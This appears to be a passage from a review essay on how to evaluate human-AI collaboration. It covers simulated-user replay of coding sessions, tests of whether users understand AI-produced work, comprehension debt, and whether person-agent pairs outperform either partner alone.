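When a user doesn't reply to an agent's output, evaluators can partly distinguish acceptance from failure by looking at what the user did next. A commit followed by a new task suggests that the user accepted the output, while repeating the request in a new session suggests that the agent failed. Neither rules out inattention, since people also commit code they have not read.

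### Replaying a user's corrections

Recorded pushback can also help evaluators test new agents. SWE-WhatIf, the replay method by Kim and colleagues, is meant to reconstruct why the user objected instead of resending the old messages, because a complaint about a premature commit makes no sense if the new agent never committed anything.

Language models extract from a recorded session what the user wanted, what would satisfy her, and what led her to make each request. In one session, a developer asked for a small change to a program's help text. A review of the change then suggested adding a short hint, and the developer asked for the hint. When the session is replayed with a new agent, the simulated developer asks for the hint only if the new agent's review also suggests one.

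Kim and colleagues define pushback as the agent actions that a user corrected, objected to or reverted, and use a language model to list them. They then replayed 89 sessions with a simulated user and two versions of an agent, one told to repeat those actions and the other to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts as the real one did, the version that avoids them should do better on a score that combines goals met with messages needed. With one simulator, that version won 66.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. With three others, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be due to chance.

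This shows that the simulated user can tell good behaviour from bad, but not that it behaves like a particular person. Its replies were closer to the real users' in style (57.0 out of 100) than in content (49.5). In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Three said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go.

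The simulated user's pushback was also imperfectly timed. In a model-based check of the replays, it asked for something too early in 33.1% of them and left out a request that still applied in 21.3%. It rarely let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in (5.6%). Another simulator, built from the user's recorded messages, did so in 96.1% of replays because it often had no message that fitted the new situation.

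Silence is also a problem for SWE-WhatIf, because Kim and colleagues assume that the real developer accepted every result she did not object to. If she overlooked a mistake, the simulated developer may treat the same mistake as acceptable in every new agent's work.

### What happens outside the log

A log records when a message arrived, but not whether the user read it. A developer may study every line of a change or look only at the agent's last sentence, and the log would be the same. Kim and colleagues' simulated user reads each of the agent's actions and its result, which few real users do.

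A user's thinking leaves almost no trace in interaction logs. For example, Baumann and colleagues calculate "cognitive efficiency" by dividing the number of characters the user typed by the lines of code committed. They acknowledge that this leaves out the time spent planning instructions and reading the agent's output.

Timestamps help only a little. When Baumann and colleagues measure session length, they leave out any period of more than two minutes in which neither side acts. This removes lunch breaks, but also long stretches of reading or thinking.

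Interaction logs also omit work done outside the conversation. A developer may fix a small error in the code editor without mentioning it, look something up, or ask a colleague. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some types of failure more than others. People can fix a small coding error without telling the agent, but they usually have to tell it when it has broken an instruction. Broken instructions may therefore look more common, relative to faulty code, than they are.

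Evaluators could fill some of these gaps by asking a sample of users a short question right after an interruption, a rejected draft or a long pause. The answers would help distinguish a change of mind from a misunderstanding. They would be less reliable for checking whether users who accepted the agent's work understood it, because people can be confident about an explanation they have misunderstood.

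## Testing what the user understands afterwards

Evaluators can test whether a user understood a result by asking her to do something with it. Suppose the Myrtle Beach traveller's plan passes every check, but then a storm cancels her flight. If she understands the plan, she knows which bookings she can move and which deposit she will lose. Otherwise, she has to start again or go back to the agent.

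Experiments also show that doing a task well and understanding the result are largely separate. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small website with AI and then asked them about their own code. After controlling for prior knowledge and the type of AI, the researchers found that the quality of a student's website barely predicted how well the student answered.

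### Four kinds of test

| Test | Example for the traveller | What it shows | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on the result | Which of your bookings are refundable? | Whether she knows what the result contains and why | A few minutes of her time, but new questions for each result |
| Similar task without AI | Plan another beach weekend alone | Whether she can now do the work herself | A second task, supervision and a comparison group |
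| Transfer task | Adapt the plan for a trip with an elderly parent | Whether she can use what she learned on a new problem | The same, plus a task that is new but still related |
| Prediction or explanation | What would the agent change if you had $200 less? | Whether she has an accurate picture of how the agent or its result works | A known right answer, or someone to grade explanations |

Tests of understanding can be very short. In *RelianceScope* (2026), a study of students writing code with a chatbot, students had up to five minutes for each of two tests, one before coding and one after. The first test lets researchers separate what students learned from what they already knew.

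Questions about a person's own work are harder to prepare because everyone's work is different. Balepur and colleagues had a language model write questions from each student's code during the session. To check that the wording did not give the answers away, they tried 12 questions on two students who had not seen the code. These students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Testing people without AI requires supervision, which existing competitions can sometimes provide. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that does not enforce limits on AI, and linked them to two in-person competitions that ban it. This approach is cheap for a study of that size, but because people choose how to practise, it cannot isolate the effect of AI as well as an experiment can.

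Evaluators also have to decide whether to announce the test. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on an aid did better at a task but worse in a surprise memory test. The memory deficit almost disappeared when people had to use the aid but knew about the test. A surprise test is therefore a better guide to what people learn when they are only trying to finish the task.

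### Practising with AI, then sitting an exam without it

The homework case that Shen and colleagues describe draws on *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

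The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was designed to protect learning. Its instructions were to give hints instead of answers, and they included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem.

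These are the average scores, with the two AI rows calculated from the estimated effects:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. Given the standard error, that loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged, so it prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more than they did from a textbook.

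Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was students using GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message they sent was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but students did not do clearly worse in the exam on problems where it tended to reason wrongly, as they might have if its mistakes had misled them. If the crutch explanation is right, today's more accurate models would raise practice scores further without improving the exam results.

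Students who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. A survey would have given a more favourable picture of both tools than the exam did.

The exam came straight after the practice, so it could not measure what students remembered weeks later. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) used a delayed test in an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Organising exercises around getting three answers in a row right helped more students reach that mark, but did not by itself improve later scores. Adding an AI tutor to those exercises raised scores on the delayed test, mostly on material the students had practised, but the gains were only marginally significant.

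Over a longer period, a tutor that coaches may help students a little. In *One Click Away*, a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, students used Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor set up to coach instead of giving answers. Their mathematics results rose by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, but the tutor may account for only part of this small gain because students received it together with the exercises.

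### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, J. H. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment for Anthropic with 52 developers, most of them junior. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. They knew that a quiz would follow, but were told to work as fast as possible.

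Everyone with AI finished both programs, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is statistically significant either way. The gap was widest on debugging questions, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

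Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How developers used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
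| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, even when it writes the code. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. People who ask about concepts may be keener to learn, whatever tool they use. To test whether asking questions helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to do so.

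The researchers ran four pilots before the main study. In the first, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. There they found participants working out answers by comparing quiz questions, so they split the quiz over several pages. Each participant in the main study received $150, or $7,800 in total for the 52 people analysed.

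### Understanding one's own code

Balepur and colleagues tested how well students understood a particular program they had built, which is different from understanding a library. The students built a version of tic-tac-toe with a 5 × 5 board and two moves per turn. One group had an agent that edited the code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students answered 12 questions without looking at their full code, then had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

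Agent users built better websites in less time but did much worse on questions about their code. They were worse at recalling what it contained, distinguishing it from an equivalent version, and saying what a piece of it was for, but not clearly worse at predicting how changes to the code would affect the website. That exception matters because programmers probably need to make such predictions more often than they need to remember a function's name.

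The two groups did about equally well at adding features, but the agent users had started with better code. When the researchers compared students whose first websites were equally good, the chatbot users did better. A task that builds on earlier work can therefore hide poor understanding, because good code is easier to extend.

Users who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who had changes accepted automatically averaged 62%. However, the first group had also scored higher on a web programming test before they started, so reviewing the changes may not explain the difference.

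Smaller studies have had more mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-participant experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students with ChatGPT scored about the same as those without it on concept questions after one assignment and better after another. One question on the second quiz could not distinguish the groups because nobody answered it correctly.

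### Comprehension debt

People who produce code faster than they come to understand it may have to learn how it works later. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and change it. Ahmad credits the term to Jason Gorman.

Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students on an eight-week software project. Some students accepted AI-generated code they did not understand and got stuck when they had to change it later. Others avoided this by rewriting the code until they understood it. The diaries show how gaps in understanding build up, but they don't provide a way to measure them.

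Software tests cannot detect this debt, since code can pass all of them without anyone understanding it. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) say it accumulates silently while features continue to ship. How often people use AI doesn't reveal much either. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that a heavy user who checks and explains everything may have little debt, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot. Storey (2026), who calls it cognitive debt, suggests watching for warning signs, such as developers who hesitate to change code or rely on the one or two colleagues who know it.

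Oertel and colleagues measured something close to the debt itself. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot. They also read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them without AI:

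| Code | Time to write it | Errors found | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved people about ten minutes of writing code but added 30 seconds to each search of it, so they could search the code about 20 times before using up the time saved. But they also missed more errors in the code they had written with AI, and a single missed error in a billing program could take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

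These figures come from very small programs that people had written in the same session. The debt could be larger in a big system. The gap could also shrink over time, because it came partly from how well people remembered the code. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. After several months, they might remember little of either kind of code.

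In this study, participants who said they understood a program better found its errors faster. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated both programs the same, so a questionnaire might have missed much of the difference.

### Insights found and errors noticed

In data analysis or research, the person often wants to learn something about the world rather than produce a working program. An evaluator could test what they learned by planting a few patterns in the dataset, like those Shen and colleagues' data scientist missed in the coffee survey, and some false statements in the agent's report. The evaluator would then count how many of each the person noticed, and ask which of their original questions they had changed and why.

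Researchers have used parts of this design. In *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), ten data workers looked for business insights with ChatGPT and wrote a summary of their analysis in a later session. A delay like this shows whether people can still find and explain what they learned. *MUSE* (2026) asked users of data-science agents how they had traced the cause of a suspicious result and checked the final result. Such interviews can reveal that someone wanted to check a result but did not know how, though researchers have to transcribe and analyse every answer.

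*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) measures both what people notice and what they believe. Participants watch for problems while an AI assistant alerts them to some of them. The researchers record which problems each person catches and how quickly, and ask about the state of the scene before and after. They score the answers by

belief error = average of (belief − truth)²

If the traveller is 90% sure that her deposit is refundable and it is not, her error is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If she is only 50% sure, it is 0.25. The score therefore penalises confident mistakes most heavily, which are the ones she is least likely to check. In the study, people's actions and their later answers often disagreed, partly because the questions also tested memory. An evaluator who relies on only one of these measures may misjudge what the person knew at the time.

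### When people delegate in order not to learn

The traveller may have used an agent because she did not want to learn about motels. Balepur and colleagues' participants preferred the agent even though they recognised they understood less of their code, and one asked what the point of learning was if AI could do the work. Deducting points for their lack of understanding would penalise the agent for doing what they wanted.

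Requiring people to understand what an agent produces could also stop them from doing useful work. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work they couldn't do before. Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly put off understanding their code. When the code fails, they have the agent fix it and then test the fix. This will work more often as agents improve, but the team will depend on access to a capable agent and on tests that cover the fault.

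This objection is convincing when people know what they are giving up and bear the consequences themselves. The students in Turkey did not know that they were learning less. One of Oertel and colleagues' participants did know, and said of some barely checked code, "That's a problem for my future self." In a company, the problem may instead fall to a colleague who never agreed to the trade-off.

Understanding therefore belongs in the score when the person will need it later, and the later need determines the test:

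- **Checking the work:** she looks for planted errors. This applies to much professional programming, since Ververs and colleagues found that developers in 2026 were still accountable for the result.
- **Maintaining it:** she makes a change some weeks later, without the agent that produced the original.
- **Defending it:** she explains the main choices to someone who can ask follow-up questions, as a financial adviser must do for a client.
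- **Repeating it:** she does a similar task alone, as students do in an exam.

The test should cover only what the user needs to know. The traveller needs to know her cancellation terms, but not how the agent searched for flights. Evaluators should also report understanding separately from completion, because a combined score could put either group in Balepur and colleagues' study ahead, depending on how much weight each measure gets.

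## Comparing the pair with the person and the agent working alone

A traveller may fully understand the plan she made with an agent, but she might still have done better by leaving the planning to the agent or doing it herself. To find out whether she would have, an evaluator has to compare the pair with each partner working alone. Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where the pair does better than either partner alone.

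### Beating both partners

Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, state the condition in terms of loss, a measure of error:

L(pair) < min(L(person), L(agent))

The pair has to do better than either partner would alone. A tie is not enough, because working together takes extra time and effort.

Suppose someone asks the Myrtle Beach traveller 100 questions about which bookings she could cancel for free:

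| Who answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Traveller alone | 40 |
| Agent alone | 20 |
| Traveller and agent together | 25 |

A study that left out the second row would report that the agent helped her avoid 15 mistakes, but it would not show that she would have avoided five more by accepting all of its output.

In some experiments, a person and an AI working together did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The example comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pairs in the meta-analysis did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the stronger partner alone. When the stronger partner was the person, pairs did 0.46 better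 than that person alone, and when it was the AI, they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Most of those experiments used older systems, but the same review describes a similar result with GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. If the pattern holds, complementarity will become rarer as agents improve, because the AI will more often be the stronger partner.

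### Why pairs lose to the better partner

Two partners can help each other only if they make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much room this leaves. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three people for each. Their figures for people and Claude Sonnet, each working alone, imply this breakdown:

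| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%. Anyone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would have been right on 78.0%.

In practice, nobody knows that in advance. Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly by comparing how confident each partner was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than the better partner alone.

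Shi and colleagues also showed people three candidate answers from the model before asking them to decide. On items the model got wrong, people's accuracy was 20.6% with these suggestions and 36.7% without. On items it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but people who saw the suggestions caught fewer of the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes was the main thing they could contribute. Shi and colleagues do not treat these differences between conditions as proof of cause, and on some items the assistant lacked the web search that the model had when working alone.

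Some pairs outperform both the person and the agent working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with advice from a language model scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better solo condition (0.484). The "human-only" participants also had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program, so the experiment measures what the language model added to that help. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, combining the best human forecaster's predictions about new ventures with the best model's did not improve on the model alone. The forecasters never worked with the model, so they could not correct it or learn from it.

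### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that AI researchers should more often test people and AI systems jointly, in what they call centaur evaluations, after the half-human, half-horse creature. Besides accuracy, they worry that if benchmarks reward models for doing human tasks on their own, developers will build models that replace people.

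The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, says that the designer of such a test has to specify who takes part, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. Performance then depends on two inputs:

Y = f(K, L)

K is the budget of tokens or computing power, and L is the person's time in minutes. The person works alone when K is zero, and the agent works alone when L is zero.

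Suppose a travel plan scores 0.50 when the traveller spends an hour on it without AI, and 0.60 when the agent writes it without her. When they work together, the plan scores 0.70 after 20 minutes of her time and 0.72 after 60. The pair scores higher than either does alone, but her first 20 minutes add 0.005 per minute to the agent's score, and the next 40 add only 0.0005 per minute. This comparison relates value to effort, as collaborative effort scaling does, but it measures effort in minutes instead of rounds and includes the person working alone.

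Setting L to zero is hard in practice because someone has to write the agent's instructions. In Shao, Wang and colleagues' *CollabSkill* (2026), 93 workers used agents on tasks from their own occupations. The same agents also worked alone, with instructions from an AI researcher. An agent working alone from an ordinary worker's first message might do worse, which would make the pair look better by comparison.

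CollabSkill gives some support to the idea that the agent that performs best alone is not always the best partner. Among three agents with similar text-based interfaces, Gemini CLI scored highest alone, followed by Codex and Claude Code. When the agents worked with people, the order was reversed. However, the solo scores ranged only from 77.2 to 79.4 out of 100, so small grading errors could have changed the solo ranking.

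Workers in the top quarter for collaboration skill beat the solo agent in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter beat it in 27%. This gap partly results from the method, because the researchers estimated each worker's skill from the results of the same sessions. The study also cannot establish complementarity, because nobody did the tasks without AI.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with no people involved. Models wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the work. The model that did a task best by itself gave the best advice on only two of seven tasks, and on three tasks the weaker model did better with no advice. It is an open question whether people would react to the advice in the same way.

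The main practical objection to centaur evaluations is that tests with people are slow and expensive. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) respond by proposing three tiers: standalone benchmarks for basic screening, simulated people for improving a design quickly, and real participants for systems close to release. They also want evaluators to measure learning, mental effort and recovery from misunderstandings alongside the team's results.

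### Tasks that neither can do alone

Luo, Ni and colleagues built the programming benchmark *CentaurEval* (2026, first posted in December 2025) for such comparisons. They hid ordinary algorithms behind vague requirements, diagrams, old code with little documentation, and business rules, and added repetitive work that would take a person a long time by hand.

They then kept a task only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 5% of its versions in a first check, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 10% in a second. This kept tasks that a model could often do alone out of the benchmark.

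The 45 participants were computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each had up to an hour per task and did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, running on Claude Sonnet 4. That gives 90 attempts in each condition, 30 at each level of difficulty:

| Who did the task | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.67% |
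| Person alone | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.89% |
| Person with Copilot | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 31.11% |

Of the five models that Luo and colleagues tested alone, Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The other four passed between 0% and 0.22% of tasks. The pairs passed 28 attempts, and the people working alone passed 17. That difference is statistically significant, but the 95% intervals are wide (22.5% to 41.3% for pairs and 12.1% to 28.2% for people).

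One task shows how the partners helped each other. Working alone, the agent followed misleading old code. A participant working with the agent recognised that the code was a distraction and chose a simpler strategy. The agent then suggested an improvement and wrote about 200 lines to carry it out, and the participant checked the result.

The benchmark shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are at work. The screening guaranteed that the models would do badly alone, so a pair only had to beat the person to count as complementary. The repetitive work and the time limit also made the person easier to beat. A company that wanted to know how often its programmers benefit from an agent would have to draw tasks at random from their normal work, including tasks the agent can finish by itself.

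### Whether newer models change the result

Luo and colleagues tested the models available in Copilot in July 2025, which did not include GPT-5. They acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model, and that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone. No one appears to have published a rerun with newer models, so the three pass rates for those models are unknown.

The 0.67% figure is almost certainly out of date. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents had to rethink and rewrite a failing document-editing system, which also takes more than following precise instructions. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, compared with 89 and 96 for two senior engineers, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. This is a single project that one company chose and scored, but it suggests that agents have become much better at the kind of open-ended work they failed at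 in CentaurEval.

If a new model passed 40% of CentaurEval's tasks alone, the 31% that pairs passed with the old model would no longer count as complementary. But pairs using the new model might pass more than 40%. The only way to find out would be to rerun every condition that includes an agent.

### Five measures for an analyst and an agent

Comparing final results does not show what went right or wrong between the partners. Li and Nakahara therefore propose five measures for one narrow kind of collaboration, in which an agent suggests a chart, an analyst accepts, rejects or changes it, and the agent keeps those judgements for later sessions.

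In the example, a factory has hundreds of sensors, and an analyst wants to find the few that distinguish faulty production runs from good ones. The chart has a vertical axis for each chosen sensor and shows each run as a line across the axes. Engineers at the plant may know which sensors matter, but a language model can't learn this from its training.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | Compare the pair's loss with each partner's loss alone |
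| Gain per intervention | Divide the fall in loss by the number of corrections |
| Appropriate reliance | Calculate acceptance rates separately for good and bad proposals |
| Retention | Count the corrections needed in later sessions, with and without the agent's memory |
| Agency, trust and load | Ask the analyst, using questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX |

If the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.50 after four corrections, the average gain per intervention is 0.05. Plotting the loss after every correction shows when further corrections stop helping. Like other measures that count interventions, though, gain per intervention doesn't account for how much thought each correction took.

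Li and Nakahara say the first four measures can be computed from interaction logs alone, but the logs are enough only for the analyst's actions. Scoring the charts also requires a reference answer, in this case a list of the sensors that matter. Few workplaces have such a list, and a plant that already had one would have little need for the analysis.

### Telling over-reliance from under-reliance

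Over-reliance means accepting proposals that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting proposals that are right. An overall acceptance rate mixes the two. Splitting it by whether the proposal was correct gives two rates:

over-reliance = wrong proposals accepted ÷ all wrong proposals

under-reliance = right proposals rejected ÷ all right proposals

Imagine that an agent proposes 20 hotels to four travellers, and that ten of the hotels meet their needs:

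| Traveller | Good hotels accepted | Bad hotels accepted | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Guessing | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trusting | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Suspicious | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The careful and guessing travellers have the same acceptance rate, although only the careful one can tell a good hotel from a bad one. The remedy also depends on the traveller, since the trusting one needs help noticing mistakes and the suspicious one needs reasons to believe a good suggestion.

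Evaluators can do this without a complete answer key by planting a few proposals they know are wrong. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with a dangerous command, which more than 86% of the testers let through. However, planted errors measure only over-reliance, and people may behave differently if they suspect a test.

Neither rate measures how someone reached a decision. A traveller who checks every hotel and one who accepts the first ten without looking would get the same scores if the first ten happened to be the good ones.

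### What the agent remembers

A traveller who explained last year that "quiet" meant quiet at night should not have to explain it again. Li and Nakahara measure retention by counting the corrections an analyst makes in each session before the chart reaches a fixed standard. The standard must be fixed because corrections could also become rarer if the analyst lowered her expectations or gave up.

They also run the same sessions with an agent that forgets everything between sessions. Without this comparison, a falling count might only mean that the later tasks were easier. In the factory data, for instance, the first block of production runs contained 44 failures, and the later blocks each contained between 11 and 21.

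Relying on memory can also create more work for the user when her needs change. A traveller with a new baby may want a different hotel from last year's, and she would have to make more corrections if the agent relied on its old notes. The test did not cover changing needs, since the list of important sensors stayed the same throughout.

### Testing the measures on a simulated analyst

Li and Nakahara's test used a program instead of a person as the analyst. The program had adjustable settings for how many of the important sensors it knew (expertise), how readily it accepted proposals (reliance) and how often it tried its own ideas (exploration). Five levels of expertise, five of reliance and three of exploration made 75 combinations, or cells.

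The pair beat both solo conditions in 34.7% of cells, or 26 of the 75. All of them had low expertise:

| Share of important sensors the analyst knew | Cells in which the pair beat both |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| A quarter | 80% |
| Half or more | 0% |

The number of corrections needed fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth when the agent retained the analyst's judgements, but rose from 1.95 to 2.47 when it did not.

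These results check the measures against known conditions, a test that any measure must pass to be useful with real analysts. Li and Nakahara set the analyst's reliance themselves, and the over-reliance score rose from 0 to 1 as they increased it. They gave one agent a memory, and the retention measure detected it. When they replaced the agent's proposals with random ones, the pair never counted as complementary.

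Passing them doesn't show how real analysts behave, because the settings were design choices, not drawn from human data. The result for experts partly follows from the design, since an analyst who knows all the important sensors already knows what raises the score. It also conflicts with the evidence from people: the most knowledgeable simulated analysts did better alone, whereas pairs in the meta-analysis gained most when the person was the stronger partner.

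The outcome also depends on what counts as a good chart. When Li and Nakahara gave more weight to readability and scale, the pair won in 67% of cells, up from 34.7%. Their next step is a study with human participants, which would be the first test of the fifth measure.

### What a better result can hide

Complementarity still compares only outputs. If the traveller and her agent made 19 mistakes where the agent alone made 20, they would pass the test even if she had spent three hours on the task and could not explain any of the bookings.

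In CentaurEval, people exchanged an average of 57 messages with the agent on easy tasks and 70 on hard ones. They reported a large rise in confidence but only a small reduction in mental effort, and more than two thirds of their attempts still failed. The pass rate measures neither this effort nor whether the people who passed could maintain their code.

A pair can also fail the test when the person had good reason to take part. For example, a student working with a tutor may solve fewer problems than the tutor would alone.

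The comparison is also hard to set up when a person's goal changes during the work. If the traveller decides on the mountains only after seeing a beach itinerary, a checker based on her first request would score the solo agent's plan higher, but one based on her final wishes would score the pair's plan higher.
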